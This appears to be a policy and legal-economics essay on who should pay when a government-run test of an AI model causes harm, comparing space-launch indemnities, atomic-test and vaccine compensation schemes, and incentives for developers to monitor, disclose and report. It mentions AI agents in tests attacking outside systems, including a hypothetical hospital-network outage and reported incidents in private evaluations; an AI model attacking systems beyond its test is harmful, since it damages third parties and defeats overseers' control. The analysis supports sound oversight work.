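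The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calculates the maximum probable loss for each launch it licenses. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Financial Responsibility for Licensed and Permitted Activities*, this is the largest loss to outsiders that has at least a one in ten million chance of occurring. If that much insurance is not available on the world market at a reasonable cost, the required amount falls. FAA (2021) describes setting the insured amount as balancing operators' premiums against taxpayers' liability.

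Inflation has raised the ceiling on the government's layer, which GAO, the auditor that works for Congress, estimated at $3.1 billion in 2017. That would be roughly $4 billion in 2026, based on consumer prices since then. Under the U.S. Code's *Paying claims exceeding liability insurance and financial responsibility requirements*, the government can pay only if Congress has appropriated the money in advance or passes a law after the accident. The President must send Congress a compensation plan within 90 days of a court decision indicating that claims may exceed the insurance. The Senate then has 60 days to consider a plan that needs new money.

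Ground Based Space Matters' *U.S. Space Launch and Reentry “Indemnification”* (2018) argues that "indemnification" is the wrong word because Congress can still decline to pay. The criticism is fair, and the difference would matter to a hospital group that had already spent years in court. If Congress refused, the launch company would remain liable. Cackley testified for GAO that the company is also responsible for everything above the government's layer. The government does not pay for harm that the company caused by wilful misconduct.

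Nobody knows how well the government layer would work in practice. GAO reported in 2012 that no outsider's claim had ever exceeded a launch company's insurance, either in the United States or in countries whose governments promise to cover more, such as China, France and Russia. SpaceNews reported in December 2024 that a defence bill would extend the government layer to September 2028, and Congress passed the extension.

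The government layer does not apply to experimental permits, which the FAA issues for reusable suborbital vehicles. A permit holder must insure up to its maximum probable loss and bears any loss above that itself. So the activity that most resembles a product test gets less government help than a routine commercial launch. By contrast, Congress gave NASA the power to indemnify developers of experimental aerospace vehicles, though the U.S. Code requires them to insure against the maximum probable loss first. Lawmakers could draw a similar line for AI between tests that a developer runs for its own purposes and tests that it runs under an agreement with a public body.

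An AI scheme could not copy the FAA's calculation, because nobody can say which losses from an unreleased agent have a probability of one in ten million. The FAA also reviews the safety of every licensed operation and can suspend licences and fine companies, while no American testing body has powers like these over AI developers. The launch rules define property damage as damage to tangible property, which could exclude most of what the hospital group lost.

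One rule from space launch would transfer well to AI testing. A launch company's insurer must pay victims even if the company broke the terms of its policy or stopped paying the premium. Victims have no influence over either failure, so they shouldn't lose their compensation because of it.

### British promises and British rockets

A British department can offer an indemnity without a specific statute. The Treasury's rules treat the indemnity as a contingent liability, meaning a cost that arises only if an uncertain event happens. If the department has no statutory power to give the indemnity, and the indemnity is worth at least £300,000 and falls outside the department's normal business, the department usually has to notify Parliament and wait 14 sitting days before committing itself. When the matter is confidential, it writes to the chairs of the relevant committees instead. Parliament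 still has to approve the money if the department has to pay.

These rules give Parliament more warning than Congress would get of an indemnity under Public Law 85-804. But they fit badly with tests before release, because 14 sitting days can take more than a month if Parliament goes into recess, so AISI's parent department would probably need a standing indemnity for a defined class of tests.

British spaceflight law treats victims more generously than American launch law does. Under the Space Industry Act 2018, an operator is strictly liable for injury and damage that its flights cause to people and property on the ground in the United Kingdom. It must also reimburse the government for claims that others bring against the state, though its licence can limit this obligation. The Secretary of State may, and in some cases must, cover losses above the operator's share. Under American law, the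 government pays only "successful" claims, and victims must win them under ordinary law.

### Charging developers for the promise

The indemnities above are mostly free to the company that receives them. Trout would instead require developers to participate and pay a fee for every training run. This would apply to developers that train models above a certain amount of effective compute, which is computing work adjusted for improvements in algorithms.

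To set the fee, a government agency would estimate how bad various disasters would be. The probabilities would come from a regular survey, perhaps once a year, of independent experts and the developers. Trout leaves the exact formula open. As an illustration, if the survey put the probability of a $50 billion disaster at 0.1 per cent for a model of a given size, that disaster would add $50 million to the fee.

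Nobody can check such an estimate against a record of past disasters. Trout therefore borrows a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Respondents give their own answer and also predict how others will answer. An answer earns a bonus if it turns out to be more common than people predicted. In the simplest version, its score is

log (actual share ÷ predicted share)

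Suppose the survey asks whether the risk of some disaster exceeds 1 per cent. On average, respondents predict that 20 per cent will say yes, but 30 per cent do. With natural logarithms, everyone who said yes scores log(0.30 ÷ 0.20), or about 0.41, and everyone who said no scores log(0.70 ÷ 0.80), or about −0.13. In Prelec's method, respondents also earn points for predicting the others' answers accurately.

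The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who believes the risk is high will expect that view to be more common than the group predicts, and so will expect an honest answer to score well. This holds only if they also believe that most others are answering honestly.

Developers have a reason to understate the risk, because lower estimates mean lower fees. Trout suggests making the survey payments very large, or leaving out a developer's own answers when calculating its individual fee. Under the second rule, a developer gains nothing directly from understating the risk, and it could raise its rivals' costs by reporting honestly. All developers would still be better off if they agreed to lie. Trout would fine collusion, reward whistleblowers, and make sure that independent experts greatly outnumber developers. It might be hard to find that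 many people who understand frontier models and have no ties to the companies that make them.

The method rewards experts for sincere opinions, but sincere experts can also be wrong. If the whole field underestimates a danger, the fee will be too low. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

For a government test, the greater weakness is that the fee may give a developer no reason to study its model. A fee based only on training compute would not fall if the developer in the hospital case paid for its $2 million study. An individual fee could fall, but only after the experts had learned about the study and believed its results. The scheme does have an advantage for such tests, because a developer could report its estimate of a risk without revealing the secret information behind it.

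Trout would spend the fees on safety research through quadratic financing, which adds more public money when more developers support a project. If four developers gave $1 million each, the project would receive $16 million in total. If one developer gave $4 million alone, the project would receive no public money. If a disaster destroyed the government too, no one would be compensated, and the fee would work only as a tax on risk.

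Trout argues for involving the government because it already bears some of the risk. It cannot credibly refuse to help after a national disaster, so developers already have an unspoken promise for which they pay nothing. This argument is persuasive for a catastrophe that shuts down hospitals across a country, but less so for one that affects a single hospital group, which a government could leave to the courts.

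### Who should bear a risk that the government requested?

The strongest argument for an indemnity is that the government asked for the dangerous version of the model. A developer that would not otherwise have switched off its filters can reasonably object to paying for the consequences. But developers also run such tests for their own purposes, and all four of Anthropic's disclosed incidents happened in private evaluations. If the developer would have run a similar test anyway, a free indemnity covers a risk it was already willing to take. The government also didn't give the model its tendency to attack outside systems. The argument works best when the developer made a special version at the institute's request and could not realistically refuse.

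Because the government controls the test, there is a case for a more limited promise to pay only the government's own share of a loss. In the earlier example, a jury put 60 per cent of the fault on an immune federal institute. If state law makes the developer liable for the whole loss, the government could indemnify it for the institute's share, $240 million. It is hard to see why the developer should bear that part. Where each defendant owes only its own share, the developer would not need this indemnity.

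If the developer runs the test on its own computers under official supervision, it controls most of the precautions, including its firewall, even though the institute has approved the protocol. An indemnity would then weaken the incentives of the party best placed to prevent an accident.

Making the government pay may not make the institute more careful, because its managers may hardly notice a bill that the Treasury pays. Charging the institute even $1 million of the loss would take a tenth of the American centre's annual budget. That would give managers a strong reason to fund live monitoring, but it might also give them a reason to avoid useful tests.

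The public also benefits from what the tests reveal. As with a cap, this is a better reason to pay developers for taking part than to reduce what they must pay for carelessness. But a fixed payment would do little for a developer that cannot buy insurance and fears a loss hundreds of times larger than the payment. Only an indemnity or a cap would remove that developer's obstacle to taking part.

An indemnity also costs taxpayers something in years without accidents. Under strict liability, a promise to cover everything above $100 million in the hospital case has an expected cost of $3 million per test if the developer skips its study. Forty tests with the same risk would have an expected cost of $120 million, 12 times the American centre's annual budget. Under Public Law 85-804, the government does not have to include that cost in any budget until an accident happens.

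### The hospital case with a deductible

Suppose Congress allows an indemnity for tests that the institute registers in advance. In return, the developer accepts strict liability and pays the first $100 million of any loss, and the government covers the rest. The hospital group recovers its $400 million without proving that anyone was careless.

The deductible alone would not persuade the developer to spend $2 million on the study, because it has the same effect on that decision as a $100 million cap. A deductible above $250 million would change the decision, but few developers would consider that much protection.

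Congress could instead make the study a condition of the indemnity. A developer that skipped the study would face a 1 per cent chance of owing the full $400 million, an expected cost of $4 million. Doing the study would cost $2 million and lower the chance of liability to 0.2 per cent. The developer would then expect to pay $200,000 towards the deductible, for a total of $2.2 million, so it would do the study even with a low deductible.

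The institute can only set conditions for risks it knows about, and the developer may know of others. The indemnity should therefore exclude concealed risks. A developer would lose its protection if the harm resulted partly from a dangerous tendency that it knew about and did not disclose to the institute before the test. Without the required study, this exclusion would reward a developer for not examining its model, since it would then have no known risks to conceal.

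As with launch insurance, the government should pay the victim first, even if the developer withheld information, and then recover what it can from the developer. If the government refused to pay and the developer had only $100 million, the hospital group would lose $300 million because the developer had misled somebody else.

| Situation | Developer finally pays | Government finally pays | Hospital group receives |
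|---|---|---|---|
| Developer did the study and disclosed the risks | $100 million | $300 million | $400 million |
| Developer broke a condition and can afford the loss | $400 million | Nothing | $400 million |
| Developer broke a condition and has only $100 million | $100 million | $300 million | $400 million |
| $100 million cap and no indemnity | $100 million | Nothing | $100 million |

A developer with only $100 million pays the same whether or not it meets the conditions, so it loses nothing if the indemnity is withdrawn. The institute would have to check the developer's finances before the test, as the FAA does before a launch. In this example, the study is worth its cost only if the developer has more than $220 million of its own money at stake.

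## How should people harmed by a test be compensated?

An indemnity does nothing for the hospital group until it wins its case, and it may not be able to win. The United States faced this problem when the government tested atomic weapons and the fallout reached people who had no part in the tests. Few of them got compensation through the courts, and Congress eventually set up a fund to pay them.

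### Why the downwinders lost in court

Between 1951 and 1962 the United States exploded 100 atomic weapons in the open air in Nevada, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act (RECA)* (2026). Wind carried radioactive dust over communities in Utah, Arizona and Nevada, and their residents became known as downwinders. Nearly 1,200 people sued under the Federal Tort Claims Act for some 500 deaths and injuries, and Judge Bruce Jenkins tried 24 of the claims as samples.

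Jenkins found in 1984 that officials had been careless. Time's *Atomic Test Case* reported that radiation sensors were few and often worked badly. Officials had also decided not to test milk, to avoid alarming the public.

In *Allen v. United States* (1984), the U.S. District Court for the District of Utah also required claimants to show that the tests had more likely than not caused their illness. This is hard because a cancer caused by fallout looks like any other. As Ball noted in *The Problems and Prospects of Fashioning a Remedy for Radiation Injury Plaintiffs* (1985), the only evidence may be that an area has had more cases than expected. Suppose a county would have had 100 cases of some cancer anyway and fallout adds 40. The chance that fallout caused any one patient's cancer is 40 in 140, or 29 per cent. If a court had only those figures, all 140 patients would lose, even though the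 tests caused 40 of the cancers.

The government won 14 of the sample claims and lost nine, with one undecided. An appeals court reversed the nine losses in *Allen v. United States* (1987). Judge Logan wrote that the discretionary function exception protected the officials' choices about monitoring and warnings, because the families could not identify any mandatory procedure that the test staff had ignored. He accepted that the government could probably have planned better. Judge Monroe McKay agreed with the result but complained that the Tort Claims Act had become largely a false promise outside minor accidents.

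The government had passed up an earlier chance to settle fallout claims. According to the journalist Susan Stranaham, a federal task force looked for a middle ground between individual lawsuits and blanket compensation. It concluded unanimously that fallout had probably caused a small number of illnesses or deaths and that the government should accept responsibility for them, but the White House disbanded the task force.

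### The Warner Amendment

The downwinders and the soldiers who took part in the tests could also try to sue the private contractors that had helped run the programme. In October 1984, a few months after Jenkins's ruling, Congress ended that option with the Warner Amendment. It turned every radiation claim against an atomic test contractor into a claim against the United States under the Tort Claims Act, including claims over tests from decades earlier. Its supporters argued that the contractors had not ordered the tests or chosen when and where to hold them.

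The contractors had little money at stake because the government already reimbursed them for any liability and legal costs, as Judge Anderson explained in *In re Consolidated United States Atmospheric Testing Litigation* (1987). Before the amendment, taxpayers would have paid a victim who won against a contractor. Afterwards, the same victim had to overcome the government's own immunities, and nobody in Anderson's case did. His court upheld the amendment and the rulings against the test participants who had sued.

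The court also held that a person has no fixed right to a tort claim until a final judgment. Congress could therefore probably change the hospital group's rights after an accident, even during its lawsuit.

The rule making the government the sole defendant is still in force, under the U.S. Code's *Contractor liability for injury or loss of property*, but it covers only radiation from atomic weapons tests. If Congress copied it for AI tests, the hospital group could no longer sue the developer or the contractor, only the institute. The discretionary function exception might well defeat that claim, leaving the group with no compensation.

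### Fixed payments without proof of causation

The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990 dropped the requirement that had defeated most of the sample claims. It pays a fixed sum to anyone who was in a listed place at a listed time and later developed a listed disease. For example, a downwinder qualifies if they spent a year in Utah between January 1951 and November 1962 and developed breast cancer at least five years after first being exposed. Applicants do not have to prove how much radiation they received, that an official was careless, or that the fallout was linked to their cancer.

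In the county with 140 cancers, the Act would pay all 140 patients $100,000 each, including the 100 whom the tests did not harm. The total would be $14 million, or $350,000 for each of the 40 cancers the tests caused. Paying everyone avoids turning away the 40 real victims, and a modest fixed sum keeps the total affordable.

Congress first set the payment at $50,000 for downwinders and up to $75,000 for people who took part at the test sites, according to TCHealth's *Radiation Exposure Screening and Education Program (RESEP)*. A July 2025 law raised both to $100,000. The payments do not rise with inflation, and the new sum buys less than $50,000 did in 1990. Lawsuits can pay more to the few who win. In litigation over radiation from the Hanford nuclear site in Washington State, a jury awarded two people with thyroid cancer a total of $550,000, but the other plaintiffs who went to trial lost,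 according to Exchange Monitor.

The 2025 law also reopened the programme, which had stopped taking new claims in June 2024, and extended it to more places. People who lived in New Mexico around the time of the first atomic test, in 1945, became eligible only 80 years later. People who lived near certain nuclear waste sites can now receive at least $50,000, or their survivors can receive $25,000. The programme is due to end on 31 December 2027.

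By 24 August 2026 the Justice Department had approved 51,994 claims worth about $3.4 billion and denied 14,522, an approval rate of 78 per cent. Another 41,152 were pending. The department's *Awards to Date* (2026) listed 3,432 approvals and one denial among claims made under the 2025 law. But 22,458 of those newer claims were still pending, and the department may have decided the easiest ones first.

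Some of the Act's smaller rules would suit an AI fund. If the department does not decide a complete application within 12 months, the applicant wins automatically. Lawyers can take only 2 per cent of the payment on most first claims. Anyone who accepts payment gives up all related claims against the government and its contractors, and the department reduces the payment by whatever the person has already received from a lawsuit.

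### Three schemes for medical injuries

The 1976 swine flu vaccination programme is a closer comparison for deciding who should be the defendant, because Congress also wanted private companies to help with something the public needed. The government feared an epidemic, and the manufacturers wanted protection from lawsuits before they would supply a vaccine. Congress made the government liable in their place, as Judge Stapleton recounted in *Gaul v. United States* (1984). Officials stopped the programme after about ten weeks, when they found an association between the vaccine and Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis.

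In 1976, the U.S. Congress directed all vaccine injury claims to the United States under the Tort Claims Act, much as the Warner Amendment later did for test injuries. But the 1976 law let victims use any ground they could have used against the manufacturer, including strict liability, and it removed the discretionary function exception for those claims. Vaccine victims therefore had a real claim under the same legal arrangement that left test victims without one.

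The government also agreed not to require proof of negligence from people who had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome after receiving the swine flu vaccine. In *Varga v. United States* (N.D. Ohio 1983), the only issues were whether the vaccine had caused the illness and the size of the damages. Causation could be hard to determine, as in a case before Judge Suttle in which the illness had begun 16 weeks after the injection. About 45 million vaccinations led to almost 4,000 claims and 1,000 lawsuits, according to GAO's *Processing of Claims Resulting From the Swine Flu Program*.

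Congress created a separate programme for ordinary vaccines in 1986. A tax on each dose pays for it, and a special court decides the claims. If a claimant's injury meets the conditions in an official table, the court presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves another cause. Other claimants must show that the vaccine more likely than not caused the injury. The programme pays reasonable legal fees even for most losing claims, so poor claimants can find lawyers.

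Only half of the 26,670 petitions decided since 1988 led to payment, according to *Data & Statistics* (2026) from HRSA, the federal health agency that helps to run the programme. But nearly a third of all the dismissals came in 2011 and 2012, when the court disposed of thousands of claims that vaccines had caused autism. Pearlman's *Report from the Department of Justice* (2025) puts the recent payment rate far higher, at about 85 per cent for decisions between June 2024 and November 2025. Most payments come from settlements in which the government does not concede that the vaccine was to blame. A decision takes two to three years on average.

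The countermeasures programme covers vaccines, drugs and devices used in declared emergencies such as the Covid-19 pandemic. Manufacturers are immune from liability except for wilful misconduct, so the programme is the only source of compensation for nearly everyone harmed. Claimants have fared far worse under it. Of the 8,004 decisions recorded in HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026), 149 found the claimant eligible, and only 90 people had received money.

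| | Swine flu, 1976 | Ordinary vaccines | Emergency countermeasures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of money | Treasury | Tax on each dose | Money that Congress provides |
| Burden of proof | Causation, but not carelessness for Guillain-Barré syndrome | Presumption for injuries in the table; otherwise more likely than not | Injury in a table, or "compelling" medical and scientific evidence |
| Time limit | Two years | Three years from the first symptom, with separate limits for deaths | One year from use |
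| Claims or approvals | Almost 4,000 claims and 1,000 lawsuits | 50 per cent of decisions since 1988; about 85 per cent recently | 1.9 per cent of decisions |
| Payments | Damages under state law | About $378,000 on average; at most $250,000 of an award for pain and suffering | Unpaid medical costs, part of lost earnings and a death benefit; nothing for pain and suffering |

The countermeasures programme's low approval rate may partly reflect weak claims, since filing is simple and many people who fell ill after a Covid-19 vaccination may have fallen ill for other reasons. But 73 per cent of the denials were for missing medical records or a missed deadline, so those claimants never got a decision on whether the product had hurt them. Some successful claimants received very little. HRSA (2025) listed a payment of $30.93 for a case of Guillain-Barré syndrome.

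The programme is also slow. It had decided a quarter of its claims by June 2024, according to GAO's *COVID-19*, and just over half by June 2026. If a legislature replaced the hospital group's right to sue with a programme like this one, it would come close to giving the developer immunity without compensating the group.

### What the logs can prove

An AI test should leave much better evidence than nuclear fallout does. The testing body can record each command an agent sends and each system it contacts, and the hospital group will have its own records. If the two sets of records match, nobody needs to argue about statistics or pay 100 people whom the test did not harm.

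The hospital group holds only half of the evidence, as Hugging Face did. A fund for AI tests should therefore search the testing bodies' logs itself when someone reports an attack. If the logs of a registered test show that an agent entered the hospital's network shortly before the outage, the fund should presume that the test caused the outage unless the institute proves otherwise. The fund should presume the same when the institute has no usable logs for a test that fits the time and manner of the attack, so that a testing body can't defeat claims by keeping poor records.

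Harm can also surface late. A malicious software package like the one in Anthropic's private test could go unnoticed for months. A one-year deadline for claims, counted from the date of the test, would exclude victims who had no way of knowing about the test. The deadline should run from the day the victim learns what caused the harm.

Classified records are the main reason to prefer a fund to a lawsuit. An administrator with a security clearance could read the logs of a secret test and tell the hospital group only that a government test had caused its outage. In court, the government might withhold those logs. But if the administrator refused the claim, the group could not check the decision. A judge with access to the records should therefore be able to review refusals, and the administrator should not work for the testing body. The radiation programme is an imperfect model. Its claimants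 can go to court after an internal appeal, but the officials who make the initial decisions belong to the same branch of the Justice Department that defends the government against tort claims.

### The hospital's own loss

None of these programmes would compensate the hospital group. The radiation and vaccine funds pay only for illness, injury and death, as did the swine flu law. A similar fund would cover a patient harmed by a delayed operation, but not the hospital's costs from cancelled procedures and rebuilt servers. A cyber agent is most likely to cause this kind of financial loss, so an AI fund that excluded it would miss most of its purpose.

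Fixed sums will not work for losses from computer outages. A schedule can set the same payment for every case of thyroid cancer, but a day's outage may cost a village clinic $5,000 and a hospital group $20 million. A compensation fund would have to examine each claimant's accounts, as an insurer does. It would also need limits, because a single attack on widely used software could cost 10,000 businesses $1 million each, or $10 billion. The fund could reasonably pay for physical injuries first, then the cost of restoring systems, and finally lost income up to a ceiling. Suppose a long outage costs a hospital group $400 million, of which $150 million is for restoration and $250 million is lost income. If the fund covered restoration and half of the lost income, it would pay $275 million.

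The hospital group may have insurance. If it has a $50 million policy, the fund could pay $350 million and leave the insurer to cover the other $50 million. Deducting insurance leaves more money for victims without insurance, but it makes the hospital's insurer, and eventually its other customers, pay for part of the harm from a government test. It would be fairer to let the insurer claim its $50 million from whoever was careless, though not from the fund. The fund should not wait for the insurer's decision before paying, because many cyber policies exclude attacks by states and an insurer might argue that a government-run test counts as one.

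A hospital in Toronto that could not sue the United States under the Tort Claims Act could still claim from a fund if the legislature allowed it. Compensation for American atomic tests shows the risk of leaving out foreign victims. The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act covers Americans who worked at the Pacific test sites, but not the Marshall Islanders who lived nearby. A settlement that took effect in 1986 gave the islands $150 million and closed American courts to their claims. The tribunal that divided the money awarded more than $2 billion, most of which it could never pay. An AI fund should cover damage wherever it occurs, and the United States and the United Kingdom could agree to treat each other's victims alike.

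### Twenty-five cents on the dollar

The Marshall Islands tribunal ran out of money because its total funding was fixed before anyone knew the extent of the damage. A liability cap also sets the total in advance. If the developer's liability is capped at $100 million and nobody else pays, the hospital group gets 25 cents on the dollar. After paying a lawyer a third of the award, it would have less than 17 cents.

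If the cap applied to the whole accident, other victims' claims would reduce the hospital group's share further. Suppose injured patients have claims worth $20 million. If everyone shares the $100 million in proportion to their claims, each victim gets just under 24 cents on the dollar. If the patients are paid first, as they should be, the hospital group gets the remaining $80 million, or 20 cents on the dollar.

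Somebody has to add $300 million to fully compensate the group. A small tax works for vaccines because it falls on billions of doses and most awards are modest. Tests of frontier AI are few, and the damages from one accident could exceed everything a fund had collected by then. A levy large enough to avoid that problem might deter developers from voluntary tests.

The fund therefore needs Treasury backing from the first day. When the radiation programme's money ran out in 2000, the Justice Department spent about a year sending some successful applicants letters promising to pay them later. Congress now provides the money automatically, and OpenOMB's *Payment to Radiation Exposure Compensation Trust Fund* shows an appropriation of about $2.18 billion for the 2026 fiscal year. Public money is easy to justify for the part of a loss that the institute caused, but the government should try to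 recover what it pays for the rest.

### Paying first and recovering later

A hospital group with no working network needs money within weeks. Even a well-funded programme may not pay that quickly. The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund (VCF, 2026) had awarded $17.21 billion by the end of February 2026, but it was only then deciding claims submitted before November 2024. An AI fund could pay part of the claim as soon as it could use the logs to link the outage to a test, and calculate the full loss later.

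The group should keep its right to sue after accepting the early payment, because victims who need cash are likely to accept poor terms and cannot yet know the size of their loss. If the final payment covers the whole $400 million, the group has nothing left to claim and the fund should take over its rights. If it covers less, the group should be able to choose between settling for that amount and suing. The Justice Department's voluntary programme for people who drank contaminated water at Camp Lejeune, a Marine Corps base, offers this choice. Mealey's *Recent Settlements Of Camp Lejeune Claims Through Program Total $175M, DOJ Says* (2026) reported 649 settlement offers in three weeks, averaging about $270,000 each, for claimants who preferred them to litigation.

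Paying victims first and recovering the money later has precedents. The swine flu law let the government recover from a manufacturer whose negligence or breach of contract had contributed to an injury. The federal oil spill fund goes further and covers lost profits. A business harmed by a spill normally claims from the responsible company first. If the company does not settle within 90 days, the business can claim from the fund, which pays and can then seek repayment from the company. The company's liability is capped unless it was grossly negligent or broke a federal safety rule.

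For AI tests, a statute should give the fund its own claim for everything it has paid out. If the fund only took over the hospital group's claim, it would face the same difficulties as the group in proving carelessness and recovering financial loss.

Even then, the fund would rarely recover the full sum. In the earlier example, a jury puts 60 per cent of the fault on the institute, 25 per cent on the developer and 15 per cent on a contractor with $20 million. The fund pays the hospital group $400 million. It recovers $100 million from the developer and $20 million of the $60 million that the contractor owes. Taxpayers bear the remaining $280 million, which consists of the institute's $240 million share and the $40 million that the contractor cannot pay.

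In that case a $100 million cap makes no difference to the developer, but it does when the developer is mostly to blame. If the developer had concealed the AI's known tendency to attack outside systems and a jury found the developer wholly at fault, the cap would stop the fund from recovering $300 million. A cap, like an indemnity, should therefore not apply to risks the developer conceals.

The government might not bring such a case, however. The institute depends on the developer's cooperation for its next test, so someone else, such as the Attorney General, should decide whether to sue. The developer would also ask for the test records to show that the institute was at fault, and the government might drop the claim to keep them secret. To avoid this, the developer could agree before the test to repay the fund if it broke stated duties, and to let an arbitrator with a security clearance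 decide whether it had. A developer that refused those terms could still take part, but its liability would not be capped.

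## Would legal protection lead developers to disclose more?

Withdrawing the liability cap from developers that conceal risks helps only if they know about the risks and would disclose them to keep the cap. A developer decides whether to look for dangers in its model, whether to tell the testing body about them before a test, and whether to report an incident afterwards. One rule can encourage one of these actions and discourage another. For example, a penalty for hiding known dangers may make a developer more likely to disclose them but less likely to look for them.

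### Looking for a danger

Suppose the developer in the hospital case thinks there is a one in four chance that its model tends to attack outside systems. A model with that tendency would have a 1 per cent chance of causing the $400 million outage, an expected loss of $4 million. A $200,000 study would show whether the tendency exists, and if it does, the developer could train it away for $1.5 million.

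Under strict liability, a developer that skips the study has a one in four chance of owing $4 million, so it expects to pay $1 million. Retraining the model without checking would cost more than that. If the developer runs the study, it pays $200,000 and has a one in four chance of having to spend $1.5 million on retraining, for an expected total of $575,000. It therefore runs the study. This fits the general result in Shavell's *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992) that strict liability gives people the right incentive to learn about the risks they create, because they bear the whole loss and so gain whatever the knowledge saves.

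Untraced attacks and liability caps weaken this incentive, just as they weaken the incentive to take other precautions. If victims traced only half of the attacks, or the law capped liability at $200 million, skipping the study would cost the developer $500,000, and the study would no longer be worth its price.

Under negligence, if the court judges a developer only by what it knew, one that never looked for the tendency owes nothing, while one that found it is careless unless it pays to remove it. But courts often ask what a defendant should have known. Under that test, skipping the study is careless, because the study and the possible retraining cost less than the $1 million of expected harm they prevent. The hospital group would still have to show what the study would have found, even though nobody ran it.

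### Why a firm might not keep watch

Monitoring a model while it runs also creates records that a claimant can use. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) analyses the same problem in firms whose employees break the law. In the paper's example, five employees commit an offence if the firm does not monitor them, and the authorities detect one offence in five. If the firm does monitor them, only three commit an offence, but the authorities detect half of the offences because they can obtain the evidence the firm has found.

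If the firm pays $10 million for each detected offence, it expects to pay $10 million in fines without monitoring and $15 million with it, plus the cost of monitoring. Doubling the fine doubles both amounts, so no fine is large enough to make the firm monitor. This result depends on how many offences monitoring prevents. If monitoring had cut offences from five to one, the firm would have expected to pay only $5 million in fines and might well have monitored.

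Monitoring may not deter an AI agent as it does an employee, but staff who watch a test live can stop the agent before it does much damage. Live monitoring is therefore attractive even to a developer that worries about lawsuits. But a developer that thinks only about its liability would rather not keep detailed logs that nobody reads until after the test, because they prevent little during the test and could identify the developer as the source of an attack.

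Arlen and Kraakman would solve this by penalising the failure to monitor. A firm would face a high penalty for each detected offence, but a lower one if it had monitored properly, investigated its suspicions and reported what it found. They set each penalty by dividing the harm by the chance of detection. For offences that each do $10 million of harm, the lower penalty would be $20 million and the higher one $50 million. The firm would expect to pay $30 million in total with monitoring and $50 million without it, so it would monitor if monitoring cost less than $20 million.

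Courts can apply this scheme only if they can tell good monitoring from bad. For AI tests, they could at least check whether anyone watched the run and whether the logs are complete.

### Telling the institute before a test

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) compares two disclosure rules for companies that can pay to learn how dangerous their products are. A company must tell customers whatever it learns if disclosure is mandatory, but shares only the good news if disclosure is voluntary.

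Compulsory disclosure makes better use of what companies already know. But if companies may withhold bad findings, more of them investigate, and they disclose more good findings. When companies are not liable for harm, either compulsory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. The same is true under negligence if courts set the right standard of care, because companies then meet the standard and pay no damages.

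Customers become suspicious of a silent company, but they do not assume the worst, because it may never have investigated. Suppose an institute deals with 12 developers. Eight have not studied their models, which have a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster on average. Of the four that have, two found no danger and say so, while the other two found a 2 per cent chance and say nothing. The institute cannot tell the ten silent developers apart, so it treats each of their models as having the group's average risk, 1.2 per cent, and the two dangerous models look safer than they are because nobody has studied the other eight.

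Under strict liability, by contrast, the disclosure rule makes no difference in the basic model. Customers know the company will compensate them, so information about the risk does not affect what they buy. Polinsky and Shavell add that if customers can take precautions, a strictly liable company has a reason to reveal even bad news, because it pays for the accidents those precautions would prevent.

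Liability can encourage a developer to disclose dangers before a test, even though the testing institute is not a customer and the hospital group, which never chose to be near the model, is even less like one. The institute can take precautions, such as closing the network connection before a risky test. A strictly liable developer would want it to do so, and would therefore want it to know why the precaution is needed. The developer has this incentive only if it expects to lose less by disclosing the danger than it would by paying for an accident.

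### Reporting an incident afterwards

Once an agent has done damage, the developer compares what it must pay if it confesses with what it expects to pay if it does not. According to Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, people report their own offences only if

penalty for reporting ≤ chance of detection × penalty for silence

A legislature can therefore reduce the penalty to that level for those who confess. This would not encourage more offences, since an offender expects the same penalty whether or not they confess. The authorities save the cost of finding the offenders who come forward. When they know about the damage but not its source, a confession ends the search. Confessing early can also limit the harm, as with a toxic spill. A hospital group that learned which agent was in its network could shut it out sooner.

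This rule is hard on victims when applied to compensation. Suppose victims can trace only a quarter of attacks like the one on the hospital group, which lost $400 million. A developer that stays silent expects to pay $100 million, so it will disclose only if it would then owe no more than that. If the law forgave the rest, the hospital group would bear the remaining $300 million. Over many attacks, victims would receive the same total as if developers stayed silent, because each would collect $100 million instead of one in four collecting $400 million. But a group that could have proved its case would receive $300 million less.

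The law could instead keep the full $400 million in damages and add a fine for staying silent. The developer would confess only if $400 million were no more than a quarter of the damages and the fine combined, so the fine would have to be at least $1.2 billion. A fine that large would be useless against a developer with $100 million. With a compensation fund, the government could pay the hospital group in full and accept less from a developer that confessed, but taxpayers would cover the difference.

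Discounts for confessing are often too small. Arlen and Kraakman found that the federal sentencing guidelines of the 1990s might only halve a large firm's fine if it reported an offence and cooperated. A firm that considered only the fine would therefore stay silent unless it had at least an even chance of getting caught. Their own penalties of $20 million and $50 million would work only if the authorities had at least a 40 per cent chance of detecting an offence the firm already knew about.

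Kaplow and Shavell give other reasons why offenders do not report themselves. Some underestimate the chance of detection or the size of the penalty, and others know that detection is unlikely in their case. Some do not realise they have done anything they should report. This last reason would apply to a developer that has never read its test logs, and no reduction in the penalty would lead it to report.

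### When silence is cheaper

Warning the institute before a test may also mean admitting to past incidents, because the best evidence of a dangerous tendency is an occasion when the model acted on it. Suppose a developer knows that its model tends to attack outside systems, and that only the institute can remove the danger, by redesigning the test. Disclosing the tendency would remove the danger, but the redesign would delay the model's release, costing the developer $5 million, and the report would expose it to another $10 million of liability for past incidents, for a total of $15 million.

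If the developer says nothing, there is a 1 per cent chance of the $400 million outage. Assume that the hospital group traces such an attack half the time and wins whenever it does. Silence then has an expected cost of

0.01 × 0.5 × $400 million = $2 million

so the developer keeps quiet.

Unconditional immunity for harm done in the test would reduce the developer's expected cost of staying silent to zero. Disclosure would still cost it $15 million, because the immunity would not cover the earlier incidents.

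A rule that barred claimants from using the report in court would help more. If it worked perfectly, it would remove the $10 million and reduce the cost of disclosure to $5 million, which is still more than $2 million. Protection from lawsuits cannot reduce the remaining $5 million because that cost comes from the delay.

The legislature could add a penalty for concealing a known danger. If the authorities detect half of all concealment and the penalty is P, silence costs $2 million + 0.5P. Disclosure is then cheaper if P is more than $6 million with the bar, or more than $26 million without it.

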